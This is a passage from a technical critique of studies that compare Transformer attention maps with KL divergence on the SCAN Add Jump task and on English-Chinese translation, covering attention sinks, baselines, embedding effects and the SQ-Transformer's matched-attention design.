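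The same arithmetic is reassuring for the SCAN model. Its twelve maps have 36 rows in total, so if the average over rows is 0.001, no row's divergence can exceed about 0.036, and no more than about 13% of any row's attention can have moved. If Jiang and colleagues summed the rows of each map instead of averaging them, both limits are lower.

Averaging over heads can hide a few important changes much more easily in a large model. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open language model, on passages from four novels. He looked for heads that help to predict the next word by attending to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Of the 16 heads he selected on one half of the novels, 13 were selected again on the other half. If those 13 heads each changed by 4.6 nats between two inputs and no other head changed,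 the average over the model would be 0.058 nats, well below 0.096.

Many of the heads in such an average contribute very little to the model's performance. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the heads of three language models one at a time and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Switching off heads that gave most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text consistently had minimal effect. An unweighted average counts these heads as much as the ones that matter to performance. Reporting the largest value and the spread across heads would be more informative, as would weighting each head by how much the model's performance drops without it.

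### Attention sinks

Removing an attention sink raised the divergence tenfold in an earlier example. If the sink receives the same share *s* of the attention for both inputs, the general rule is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = (1 - s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{rest}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{rest}}),$$

where the rows on the right are the rescaled rows without the sink. The rows (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) have a divergence of 0.042. Without the sink they become (0.80, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.80), and the divergence is 0.83, twenty times as large. By the same factor, 0.096 nats in a head with such a sink would correspond to 1.92 nats among the other tokens. If the sink's own share also differs between the inputs, the change in that share adds a further term.

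Sinks this strong are common in large language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the share of heads giving the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, sinks received 60% of all attention, peaking at 84% in layer 2.

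Most of these models let a word attend only to earlier words, which makes the first token the only one that every word can attend to. Sinks can form without that restriction, as BERT's separator token already suggested. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found them in LLaDA-8B, a language model whose attention runs in both directions, like an encoder's. Sinks are not equally common in all models, though. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) found that a single position dominates only about 3% to 5% of heads in three models that generate images.

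It is less clear whether sinks affect the two figures from Jiang and colleagues. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models on texts of different lengths and found essentially no sinks in those given only 128 tokens at a time. SCAN commands are far shorter, so sinks may well have no effect on the 0.001 figure. But their models were not encoders, so it would be safest to measure the sinks directly.

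Such a measurement needs a definition of a sink that works for short inputs, and the usual ones do not. One definition in the survey by Su and colleagues counts a token as a sink if it receives more than τ times the average token's total attention, and one study set τ to 1,000. Each row of the attention map adds up to one, so the average token receives a total of one, and no token can receive more than the number of rows. With that threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink. Barbero and colleagues normally use a threshold of 30% of a head's attention. In a three-word command, a head that attends evenly gives the first word 33%, so it would count as having a sink.

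Once a study has identified the sinks, it should remove them from the maps but leave them in the input. Barbero and colleagues trained a model on texts that all began with a special marker, then ran it without the marker. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, but the model's prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so its maps no longer came from a working model. Removing only the first token from the maps may not be enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which studied 11 model families, reports that weaker sinks form at other tokens in the middle layers.

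A sink also affects how a model responds when a word changes. When Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, another language model, the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors without the marker at the start of the prompt. They argue that sinks exist partly to limit this spreading. A low divergence between two sentences could therefore mean that the model is generally insensitive to single words, whether or not the words are of the same kind.

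### What to compare the number with

A head that attends evenly gives each word of a three-word command a weight of one third, whatever the words are. Its divergence is therefore zero for any two inputs of equal length, even unrelated ones. A head that always attends to the previous word also scores zero. Such patterns are not rare. In Oskin's census, the previous token was the main destination of attention for 214 of the 1,024 heads after he excluded the sinks, although few heads attended to it exclusively. Gao and colleagues measured how far attention follows such patterns by predicting each layer's weights from three rules that ignore content: attend to the first word, the previous word, or the word itself.

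A small divergence between parallel expressions is evidence of a common structure only if the same model gives a larger one for expressions that differ in structure. In SCAN, for example, "walk left" can be compared with "walk right", which has the same structure, and with "walk twice", which does not. Both comparisons change only the second word, so a higher divergence for "walk twice" could not be due to the number or position of the changed words.

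Comparing random pairs of inputs of the same length shows how much a model's attention maps vary in general. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so this baseline can be low. Jiang and colleagues give no figure for random pairs or for pairs with different structures. The 0.096 for parallel sentences in their translation model would be a strong sign of systematicity if unrelated sentences averaged 2, but no sign of it if they averaged 0.10.

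#### Untrained models

Computing the divergence on an untrained model shows what values the measure gives before any learning. Other interpretability methods have given similar results for trained and untrained models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied a popular method that breaks a model's internal vectors into features, describes each feature in words, and scores how well the description predicts where the feature appears. The scores for trained language models largely overlapped with those for models with random weights.

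The formula for shifted scores shows how the same thing could happen with attention. Suppose an untrained model's scores are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the scores for two unrelated inputs then has a variance of 2σ², so the divergence in a long row is about σ². A standard deviation of 0.03 gives a divergence of roughly 0.001, and one of 0.31 gives 0.096. An untrained model could therefore produce either divergence, depending on the size of its random weights.

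Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, compared trained and untrained Transformers built to predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements. They multiplied the attention maps of successive layers together to estimate how much each measurement contributes through attention. The measurements' shares and ranking differed between the trained and untrained models. Training evidently changed the attention, but the study did not compare pairs of inputs, so it provides no baseline for the divergence between two sentences.

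#### Retrained copies

One reason to train the same model again from different random weights is to measure the divergence between "walk around left" and "jump around left" in each copy. If it is 0.001 in one copy and 0.2 in another, we can infer little about the architecture or the training data from a single copy's figure.

Researchers can also compare the copies' attention on the same input to see how much it varies between models that perform equally well. This requires matching the heads, as it does for any two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in several copies of Pythia, a family of research models. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, but in different places in the network.

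In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of several small language models. They paired each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a reference value from short inputs cannot be used for long ones. The vectors passed between layers were much more alike across copies than the attention maps were, which suggests that quite different attention patterns can lead to similar results.

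A cosine similarity of 0.70 does not correspond to any particular KL divergence, so these results do not directly provide a threshold for judging whether a divergence of 0.001 or 0.096 is small. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to sinks. It is 0.999 for the rows (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.01, 0.04), even though the weights on the last two words are swapped.

#### A threshold from two similar models

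Gao and colleagues took a more practical approach in their study of how model size and instruction training affect attention. To judge whether a divergence between two models was large, they used as a threshold the divergence between two models that should be almost the same, versions 0 and 1.1 of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. These versions had the same training data and strategy and differed only in minor details, such as the separators between turns of a conversation. Gao and colleagues counted any divergence above the threshold as relatively large and any below it as small, though "not necessarily negligible".

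By this standard, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention substantially in all three model families tested. Instruction training did so only in the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Putting an instruction in front of a sentence also produced divergences well above the threshold, especially in the earlier layers. Before computing these divergences, the researchers removed the start-of-text marker, because the study's human readers never saw it, and rescaled the rows. Removing the marker also removes what is usually the strongest attention sink.

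The method gives "small" a definite meaning, and both Vicuna versions began as the same LLaMA model, so their heads should still correspond. But a single pair of models cannot show how much the threshold would vary between pairs. Gao and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter pair throughout, considering it stricter because its divergence was lower and less variable than the 7-billion-parameter pair's. A lower threshold makes it harder to call a change small but easier to call one large, and they drew both kinds of conclusion. The threshold also comes from two models given the same input, whereas the instruction comparison is between two inputs.

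A similar threshold for SCAN would take little compute to obtain. One could take a trained model, continue training two copies of it on the same data in different random orders, and measure the divergence between the two copies' attention maps on "walk around left". If the divergence between "jump around left" and "walk around left" within one copy were below this threshold, it would be no larger than what a little extra training produces by chance.

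## What did comparing "jump around left" with "walk around left" show?

Jiang and colleagues trained the same small Transformer design on four versions of the Add Jump training set, each with a different number of primitives. With the original four primitives, the model failed almost every test command, and some of its attention maps for "jump around left" looked clearly different from those for "walk around left". With about twenty times as many primitives, it answered every test command correctly, and the KL divergence between the maps fell to 0.001. Matching attention and correct generalisation therefore appeared together in these models, but the larger training sets also changed the word embeddings, which could have produced both results.

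### The four models

Jiang and colleagues compared each trained model's twelve encoder attention maps for "walk around left", a training command, with those for "jump around left", a test command. These models represent each token as a vector of 256 numbers.

The larger training sets came from *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (Zhou, Jiang and Bansal, 2023), an earlier paper in which the same three researchers studied why models trained on bigger and more varied datasets generalise better. They kept SCAN's grammar and added invented primitives such as "walk1", along with commands that use them, such as "walk1 around left". The set called 20x has 84 primitives. The added data contains many more words that behave as "walk" does, but "jump" still appears only on its own, so the model gets no examples of how "jump" behaves in a longer command.

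*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* had already reported large gains on SCAN from extra primitives. Zhou and colleagues added a systematic comparison, with five training runs for each training set and the same number of training steps in every run. A model with a larger training set therefore did not train for longer, and it saw each example less often.

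The table gives the accuracies on Add Jump from both papers. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs.

| Training set | Jiang and colleagues, models whose maps they compared | Jiang and colleagues, five runs | Zhou and colleagues, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.67% | – | 3.49 ± 1.65% |
| 2x | 15.78% | 40.04 ± 17.3% | 77.37 ± 17.74% |
| 20x | 100% | – | 99.68 ± 0.32% |
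| 200x | 100% | – | 99.93 ± 0.04% |

The standard test set has 7,706 commands, so the model trained on the original set got about 280 of them right and the 2x model about 1,200. Jiang and colleagues report that as the number of primitives grew, the divergence between the two commands decreased and accuracy rose.

They also plotted the maps for "look around left" and "run around left", which were both in the training data. In the model trained on the original set, several maps for "jump" differed from those for all three familiar verbs. This suggests that the unfamiliar verb was the exception, and that the model did not simply have a different map for every verb. In the 20x model, the maps for all four commands were very similar.

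### How much the trend can support

Jiang and colleagues report seeing more of this reuse across the whole test set in the model with the larger vocabulary, but the divergences they give for these four models all come from one pair of commands. That pair covers only one of SCAN's constructions, "around left", so the comparison doesn't show whether the maps for "jump twice" or "jump opposite right after run" match those for the corresponding "walk" commands equally well.

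The accuracies, by contrast, cover all 7,706 commands. The 2x model must have got some right and others wrong, and its divergence on "jump around left" may not be typical of either group.

Four models are also very few for a correlation. Even if the divergence fell at every step from the original set to 200x, four unrelated numbers would be in that order by chance one time in 24. Two of the four accuracies are 100%, so the comparison is effectively between two models that mostly fail and two that always succeed.

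The 2x model is the only one in between, and its accuracy is the least reliable of the four. In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues report an average of 40.04% over five runs for an ordinary Transformer on a 2x training set, and Zhou and colleagues report 77.37%. The gap between these averages is more than three times its standard error, so luck in the starting weights is unlikely to explain all of it. Some detail of the data or the training probably differed as well. The 2x model here scored 15.78%, well below both averages, and another could easily have scored 60% or more. Its divergence might or might not have been lower too, and knowing which would help a good deal in judging whether accuracy and divergence are connected.

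Models trained on the same 2x data from different random starting weights differ widely in accuracy, even though they have seen the same words and commands. If the more accurate ones also had lower divergences, vocabulary size could not be the reason. Comparing twenty or thirty such models would be a far better test than comparing four models trained on four different datasets, and models of this size take little compute to train.

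A comparison within a single model would take even less work. Each test command has a counterpart with "walk" in place of "jump". For the 15.78% model, one could compute the divergence for all 7,706 pairs and check whether it is lower for the roughly 1,200 commands the model got right than for the roughly 6,500 it got wrong. Longer commands are probably harder and may also have different divergences, so the check should compare commands of the same length.

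### Closer embeddings as a common cause

Zhou and colleagues looked at the embeddings of the four original verbs in two models, one trained on the original set and one on the 20x set. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, and recorded each verb's position along the top two directions.

| Verb | Original set | 20x set |
|---|---|---|
| jump | (−0.84, 0.57) | (0.41, 0.11) |
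| walk | (0.02, 0.59) | (0.49, −0.01) |
| look | (0.75, 0.15) | (0.45, 0.50) |
| run | (0.20, −0.13) | (0.75, −0.10) |

In the first model, "jump" is on average 1.25 from the other three verbs, which are 0.74 from each other. In the 20x model, these distances are 0.31 and 0.49, so "jump" is in the middle of the group. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model generalises because it can better represent the syntactic similarity between "jump" and the more common verbs. The change is large, although the distances cover only two directions, a small part of an embedding, and the table includes only one model of each kind.

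Closer embeddings would make the attention maps more alike even if the maps had nothing to do with the model's success. Take the row for "around" in the first layer. Replacing "walk" with "jump" leaves the query for "around" unchanged, along with the keys for "around" and "left". Only the verb's key changes, so only one attention score in the row does. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two verbs' embeddings, $W_K$ the matrix that produces keys, and *p* the weight that "around" gives to "walk". The rule that a small divergence is about half the variance of the shifts in the scores then gives

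$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p) \left( \frac{q_{\text{around}} \cdot W_K \delta}{\sqrt{d}} \right)^2.$$

The divergence depends on the square of $\delta$, so halving the distance between the embeddings cuts the divergence to about a quarter. In the two directions that Zhou and colleagues recorded, the distance between "walk" and "jump" fell from 0.86 to 0.14, a factor of about six. If the whole distance shrank that much and nothing else changed, the divergence in this row would fall by a factor of about 36. This approximation is rough when the embeddings are far apart, and the later layers are more complicated, but the change in the embeddings alone should still cause a steep drop in the divergence.

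The same change could also produce correct answers in a way that does not depend on the maps. If the model represents "jump" almost like "walk", apart from whatever identifies the action, the feed-forward layers and the decoder receive inputs similar to those they handled in training, so they can apply what they learned about "around left".

Jiang and colleagues themselves give some support to this alternative. They plotted the embeddings of a model trained on the original set and found "jump" and "walk" far apart. They write that this distance prevents the model from generalising to commands such as "jump twice". The distance might do so by disturbing the attention maps, the content that the maps mix, or both. Their measurements on the four models are compatible with all three possibilities.

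### Is this a mechanistic explanation?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their observation provides "a mechanistic explanation" of how more complex training data lead to better generalisation. This claims more than the comparison supports. A mechanistic explanation would identify the parts of the model that produce JUMP in the right places, describe what each part does, and predict the effect of changing one. The average divergence does not identify any particular head, and nobody altered a head in this comparison to see whether the answer changed.

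The four models would show the same pattern, with lower divergences where accuracy is higher, even if attention were only a by-product of the embeddings. Copying the attention weights from "walk around left" into the run on "jump around left" would test whether attention contributes to the failure. If the failing model then gave the right answer, its attention must have been part of the problem.

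The paper is more careful elsewhere. The introduction presents the reuse of attention patterns as a hypothesis about what a Transformer needs to generalise, and the discussion of related work calls the finding a correlation. Jiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by building a Transformer whose design encourages matching maps. The comparison of the four models was a good reason to try this, since it showed that an ordinary Transformer can reach almost identical maps without special design.

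Another possibility is that the larger vocabulary made attention less sensitive to words in general. A model that has to handle 84 interchangeable verbs could learn heads that attend by position, regardless of the words there. The paper doesn't report the 20x model's divergence on commands with different structures, a baseline that would show whether this happened.

### Why more verbs might help

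The evidence that extra primitives improve accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that attention explains the improvement. Zhou and colleagues also saw the improvement on a related test, SCAN's Around Right split, in which "right" appears in training but never after "around". Accuracy rose from 19.86% with the original set to 73.02% at 2x and 99.38% at 20x. The gains were smaller on GeoQuery, a set of English questions written by people and paired with formal database queries. Accuracy on the harder of its two splits rose from 42.37% to 47.85% at 20x, then fell to 45.70% at 200x.

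The proposed explanation is that a larger vocabulary favours learning the rules over memorising. A model can do well in training either by storing the answer to each command separately or by learning what each word contributes and how the contributions combine, but only the second approach helps with new commands.

The number of commands a model would have to memorise grows quickly under SCAN's grammar. A primitive can stand alone or combine with "left" or "right" in three ways ("walk left", "walk opposite left" and "walk around left"), which makes seven forms. Each form can occur as it is or with "twice" or "thrice", giving 21 phrases per primitive. "Turn" always needs a direction, so it has only six forms and adds 18 phrases. The four primitives and "turn" together give 102 phrases, and joining any two of them with "and" or "after" brings the total to 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, the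 size of the dataset.

In the original Add Jump training set, three primitives appear in all 21 phrases. A model could store 63 separate answers, or it could learn three verbs and 21 patterns, 24 things in all. With 83 primitives in all 21 phrases, it would have to store 1,743 answers or learn 104 things. Storing the answers would then take about seventeen times as many items as learning the rules, up from less than three times as many.

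A Transformer of this size can probably store 1,743 short answers, so this argument is about which solution training finds more easily. Zhou and colleagues describe memorising and rule learning as two tendencies that a model can mix.

A geometric argument supports the same conclusion and relates more directly to the attention maps. A model learns to ignore the choice of verb from the differences between verbs that appear in the same constructions. Three verbs have only two independent differences. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction has on average 2/256, or 0.8%, of its squared length in the plane they span. If the embedding of "jump" starts at random, almost all of its difference from "walk" lies in directions where training does not push the queries and keys to treat verbs alike. With 83 verbs, there are up to 82 independent differences, and the share rises to as much as 32%.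 At 200x, the verbs outnumber the dimensions, and their differences can span the whole space.

At 20x, the share is still well below one but accuracy is close to 100%, so coverage can't be the whole explanation, at least in this simple form. The embedding of "jump" evidently also moves towards the others during training, which reduces the remaining difference.

#### More words or more data?

The 20x set has more primitives than the original, but it also has more examples, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues removed some of the added examples from the 20x set until it was the size of the 2x set. This left many more primitives, with fewer examples of each. They did this for Around Right and GeoQuery, but not for Add Jump.

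| Training set | Around Right | GeoQuery, harder split |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.86 ± 10.41% | 42.37 ± 3.26% |
| 2x | 73.02 ± 20.12% | 45.92 ± 3.17% |
| 20x primitives, cut to the size of 2x | 96.09 ± 4.33% | 43.55 ± 1.82% |
| 20x primitives, full size | 99.38 ± 0.68% | 47.85 ± 3.89% |
| Entire vocabulary copied 200 times | 95.50 ± 7.48% | 43.55 ± 1.01% |

On Around Right, the variety of primitives accounts for most of the improvement. Going from 2x to the reduced 20x set adds 23 points with no increase in the number of examples, while restoring the missing examples adds only another three, which could be noise. On GeoQuery, by contrast, more primitives with fewer examples of each gave a slightly lower average than the 2x set, and the gain came only with the full amount of data. Add Jump resembles Around Right much more than GeoQuery, so variety is probably the main factor there too,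 but these experiments don't show this directly. There is also no version with more data and the same primitives, because SCAN's grammar allows a limited number of commands for a given vocabulary.

The last row of the table comes from a cruder method, in which Zhou and colleagues copied the whole vocabulary, including words such as "twice" and "around", and rewrote the training set with the copies. This method doesn't require knowing which words are verbs, yet it raised accuracy on Around Right to 95.50%. A model can therefore benefit from more varied words even when nobody chose them to fill a particular slot.

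#### The effect of repetition

With a larger dataset, a model also sees each example less often in a fixed number of training steps. Zhou and colleagues suspected that frequent repetition encourages memorising, and tested this on GeoQuery by changing when the model saw each example. The model trained on only a fifth of the examples for the first fifth of the steps, and the rest were added gradually until the set was complete after four-fifths of the steps. On the harder split, this lowered accuracy from 42.37% to 24.84%. When the early examples contained only a fifth of the primitives, accuracy fell to 1.65%.

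With the 20x data, repeating examples made little difference, since a fifth of that set is still large. Restricting the early primitives lowered accuracy from 47.85% to 31.40%, which is worse than the original dataset in its normal order. A large vocabulary evidently helps less if most of it appears late in training. But these schedules also leave less time to learn the examples introduced last, so repetition may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

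#### Simpler examples

A large vocabulary does not guarantee success on "jump". Zhou and colleagues also built SCAN\*, which adds more verbs to SCAN and lets commands join any number of phrases. On its version of the Add Jump test, a model trained on commands of up to 500 words scored 16.65%. Limiting the training commands to 62 words raised the score to 47.31%. In a separate test, they kept the total number of verbs fixed but allowed at most two different verbs in each training command, and accuracy reached 49.14%.

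Shorter commands make it easier to learn which word produces which part of the output. Two training sets with the same number of primitives can therefore lead to quite different results on "jump" if their commands differ in length. Comparing the attention maps of models trained on such sets would show whether the KL divergence changes with accuracy when vocabulary size is fixed.

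## Does forcing attention maps to match make a model generalise?

Forcing attention maps to match can help a model generalise, but it is not enough by itself. Jiang and colleagues built the SQ-Transformer ("Structurally Quantized") to test their hypothesis about attention. One version gives identical encoder maps to commands that differ only in words of the same kind. On the Add Jump set with twice as many primitives, this version raised average accuracy from 54% to 99%. In translation, the same design did worse than ordinary attention, and a looser version did better than both. Other researchers have built models whose maps match perfectly but which still fail most of the Add Jump test.

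### How the SQ-Transformer groups words

The model sorts its vocabulary into clusters. Besides an embedding for each word, it has a small set of vectors called codes. It assigns each word the code closest to its embedding, and words that share a code form a cluster. Jiang and colleagues used six codes for SCAN's 13 input words and four special markers, and 64 codes for the 2,004 English tokens in their translation data.

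Nobody tells the model which words are verbs. It learns the clusters in training, using an updated form of Brown clustering, a 1992 technique that groups words by the company they keep. A separate network takes the codes of the surrounding tokens and predicts the cluster of the token in the middle. Training then minimises, along with the usual errors, the quantity

$$\alpha \left[ H(q, p) - H(Z) \right].$$

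Here $H(q,p)$ is the cross-entropy between a word's actual cluster and the prediction from its context, which is low when the context predicts the cluster well. Putting every word in one cluster would make the prediction trivial. The second term prevents this by rewarding a high $H(Z)$, the entropy of the clusters' overall frequencies, which is greatest when all clusters are equally common. The constant α weights the whole expression.

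Predicting from codes rather than words helps the network group words that rarely occur in the same contexts. Jiang and colleagues give the examples "The police arrested a thief" and "The professor appraised a student". The words around "police" and "professor" have little in common, but if "arrested" and "appraised" share a code, and "thief" and "student" share another, the network receives the same context for both and predicts the same cluster for "police" and "professor".

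"Jump" is a harder case because the only context it shares with "walk" in training is the one-word command. Jiang and colleagues prove that two words appearing only in the same contexts must end up in the same cluster if the cross-entropy reaches its minimum of zero. At zero, each context predicts a single cluster with certainty. But "walk" also appears in many contexts where "jump" does not, so the theorem doesn't cover this pair.

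The one-word commands had to appear often in the training set. With 1 or 10 copies of each, the SQ-Transformer got less than 5% of the test right. It got 79.38% right with 100 copies and everything right with 1,000. The number of codes also mattered. With 12 codes instead of six, "jump" ended up in a cluster of its own. The settings therefore reflect some knowledge of the answer, even though nobody labels the words.

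### Why the Systematic Attention Layer gives zero divergence

The strict version of the model uses what Jiang and colleagues call a Systematic Attention Layer. Every token has two vectors in this layer. One, $z$, starts as the code for the token's cluster, and the other, $x$, starts as the word's own embedding. Writing the sources of the queries, keys and values in that order, the layer computes

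$$z_{l+1} = \mathrm{Attn}(z_l, z_l, z_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = \mathrm{Attn}(z_l, z_l, x_l),$$

with the same weight matrices in both calculations. The codes alone determine where attention goes, and the words supply the content that it moves.

If "walk" and "jump" share a code, the encoder's attention maps for "walk around left" and "jump around left" are identical in every layer. We can prove this by a short induction. Let $z$ be the code vectors for the first command and $z'$ those for the second.

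1. Before the first layer, the codes agree at every position. Any position vectors agree too, because they depend only on where a token stands. So $z_0 = z'_0$.
2. If $z_l = z'_l$ at some layer, every head computes the same queries and keys for both commands, and hence the same attention scores. The softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so the two maps match and the KL divergence of every row is exactly zero.
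3. The same layer mixes equal code vectors in equal proportions, and any further processing of the result starts from equal inputs. So $z_{l+1} = z'_{l+1}$, and step 2 applies to the next layer.

This argument doesn't depend on the word vectors, so they can differ by any amount. The difference between a head's outputs for the two commands therefore comes only from the content, not from rerouting. In the first layer, only the verb's value vector differs, so the verb's identity reaches each position in proportion to that position's attention weight on the verb.

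The guarantee holds only for words that the model has put in the same cluster, so it doesn't cover "jump" if that word has its own code. It also doesn't cover cross-attention, the part of the decoder that determines which input tokens each output symbol draws on. Jiang and colleagues used the ordinary word vectors there because accuracy on SCAN fell when they computed cross-attention from codes.

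A zero divergence produced this way is also less informative than one measured in an ordinary Transformer. In the plot of the embeddings the SQ-Transformer learned on SCAN, "around" is grouped with "opposite", and "and" with "after". If the codes follow these groups, "walk around left" and "walk opposite left" also have identical encoder maps, although the first requires eight actions and the second three. The model can still distinguish the commands through the content of the vectors and cross-attention. But the zero divergence reflects only which words share a code, so it doesn't show whether the model should treat the two commands alike.

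### A penalty instead of a guarantee

The looser version, the Systematically Regularized Layer, leaves attention as it is in an ordinary Transformer, with queries, keys and values all computed from the word vectors. It runs the same layer on the codes as well, and adds a penalty to the training objective for the distance between the two outputs:

$$\beta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \| x_l - z_l \|^2.$$

This pulls parallel sentences together indirectly. If two sentences have the same sequence of codes, they have the same $z_l$, and the triangle inequality gives

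$$\| x'_l - x_l \| \le \| x'_l - z_l \| + \| x_l - z_l \|.$$

When both sentences have outputs close to the code's output, their outputs must also be close to each other, but their attention maps can still differ. If two tokens have the same value vector, a head can divide its attention between them as (0.9, 0.1) for one sentence and (0.1, 0.9) for the other without changing its output, even though the KL divergence is 1.76 nats. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a low divergence, so one has to measure the maps directly.

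The penalty can't reach zero in a model that works, because the encoder's final outputs for "walk around left" and "jump around left" have to differ. The constant β sets the balance between processing the two commands similarly and keeping their different words distinct.

### Opposite results on SCAN and translation

Jiang and colleagues tested both layers on Add Jump and on CoGnition, an English-to-Chinese translation dataset whose test sentences combine familiar words and structures in new ways. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

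| Version | Add Jump 2x, accuracy | CoGnition, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, with maps forced to match | 99.42 ± 0.98% | 59.85 ± 0.49 |
| Clusters, with the penalty on outputs | 47.36 ± 20.83% | 62.35 ± 0.52 |
| Clusters only | 53.79 ± 18.36% | 61.11 ± 0.34 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 40.04 ± 17.3% | 60.45 |

The third row is the best baseline for the first two, because all three versions learn clusters and differ only in how they use them. On SCAN, forcing the maps to match adds 46 percentage points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. The penalty has no detectable effect there, because runs vary so much that its six-point drop is only about half a standard error. In translation, forced matching lowers BLEU by 1.3 points and the penalty raises it by 1.2. Both changes are more than four standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

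The result held on SCAN's Around Right split, where forced matching raised accuracy from 69.47% to 99.63%. On COGS, a larger set of English sentences paired with logical forms, accuracy rose only from 82.60% to 83.36% with the penalty. Jiang and colleagues report no improvement on the COGS examples that need deeper nesting of phrases, which they attribute to the model clustering words but not phrases.

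These experiments are much better evidence about cause than the comparison of four models trained on different vocabularies, because they change only the attention and keep the training data and clustering the same. On Add Jump, something about computing attention from shared codes clearly helps.

The codes may help for a reason other than the match between the maps at test time. They also keep the verb's identity out of the encoder's attention throughout training, so the encoder can't learn one routing for "walk" and another for "run". Perhaps a model that can't store verb-specific routes has to learn rules that work for any verb. In that case the benefit comes from the constraint on training, and copying the right maps into an ordinary trained model might not reproduce it. Jiang and colleagues also don't report the divergence between the "walk" and "jump" commands for the other two versions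 in the table, so we can't tell whether the penalty failed on SCAN because it left the maps different or whether it made them similar without improving the answers.

The quality of the clusters matters too. When a standard clustering method replaced the context-based one, the strict version averaged 78.44% on Add Jump, with a standard deviation of 34.01. Scores can't exceed 100%, so at least one of the five runs must have scored below 30%. An obvious explanation is that "jump" landed in the wrong cluster in that run, which would have removed the guarantee for the commands being tested.

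The translation results show that identical maps can be harmful. Jiang and colleagues argue that attention in natural language sometimes has to depend on a word's meaning as well as its grammatical role, and that shared codes prevent this.

The penalty improves translation, but the benefit may not be specific to new combinations of words. In a separate comparison on CoGnition, the SQ-Transformer with the penalty scored 62.78, 2.3 points above the ordinary Transformer's 60.45. It also gained between 0.7 and 1.4 points on four standard translation tasks between English and German or French, where the test sentences resemble the training sentences. Part of the improvement on CoGnition could therefore be a general benefit of constraining the model during training.

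Error rates on the new phrases are more informative. An ordinary Transformer made a mistake in the new phrase in 29.55% of test sentences, compared with 18.14% for the full SQ-Transformer. The ordinary Transformer got 61.62% of the phrases wrong in at least one sentence, compared with 48.89% for the SQ-Transformer. Because the full SQ-Transformer uses both the penalty and the clusters, these figures do not separate their effects.

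### Did the penalty make the maps more alike?

Jiang and colleagues collected 48 pairs of sentences from the CoGnition test set. The SQ-Transformer assigns the same sequence of codes to both sentences in each pair, such as "he stopped every girl" and "he found each child". The team then compared the attention maps within each pair, using both the SQ-Transformer with the penalty and an ordinary Transformer.

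| Measure | SQ-Transformer with penalty | Ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence | 0.096 nats | infinite for 38 of 48 pairs |
| Heads that agree on the top token | 79.8% | 72.8% |

The infinite divergence in the first row does not show how large the difference is, because a single stored zero can make a divergence infinite. Jiang and colleagues do not explain what caused the infinities, and they give no average for the ten pairs on which the ordinary Transformer's divergence was finite. That average would have allowed the only like-for-like comparison, though ten pairs chosen for having no infinities might also have been the easiest ones.

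The second measure shows a much smaller difference. Each model has 48 encoder heads, and the percentages correspond to about 38 heads in agreement for the SQ-Transformer and 35 for the ordinary one. By this measure, the ordinary Transformer already treats most of these pairs much alike. The paper doesn't report a margin of error or results for retrained copies of the two models, so the gap of about three heads could be chance variation between training runs.

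The choice of pairs also favours the SQ-Transformer. The pairs were chosen using its own clusters, and the penalty trains it to produce similar outputs for sentences with the same codes. The test therefore excludes any parallel sentences that the model gives different codes. If it had put "girl" and "child" in different clusters, for example, the test would leave out "he stopped every girl" and "he stopped every child", even though a linguist would count them as parallel and their maps might be very different. Choosing the pairs with a part-of-speech tagger, or by hand, would remove this advantage.

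Many of the pairs are also very easy. "Taylor hated the small building" and "Taylor hated the large building" share four of their five words, so almost any model should produce similar maps for them. A stricter test would change every content word and keep the sentence structure.

The list of pairs in the February 2024 preprint also appears to include at least one pair made up of the same sentence twice ("He looked under any small chair on the floor"). Identical inputs have identical maps, so this pair would have a divergence of zero in any model. It would lower the SQ-Transformer's average only slightly, from about 0.098 to 0.096, and it would have to be one of the ten pairs with a finite divergence in the ordinary Transformer.

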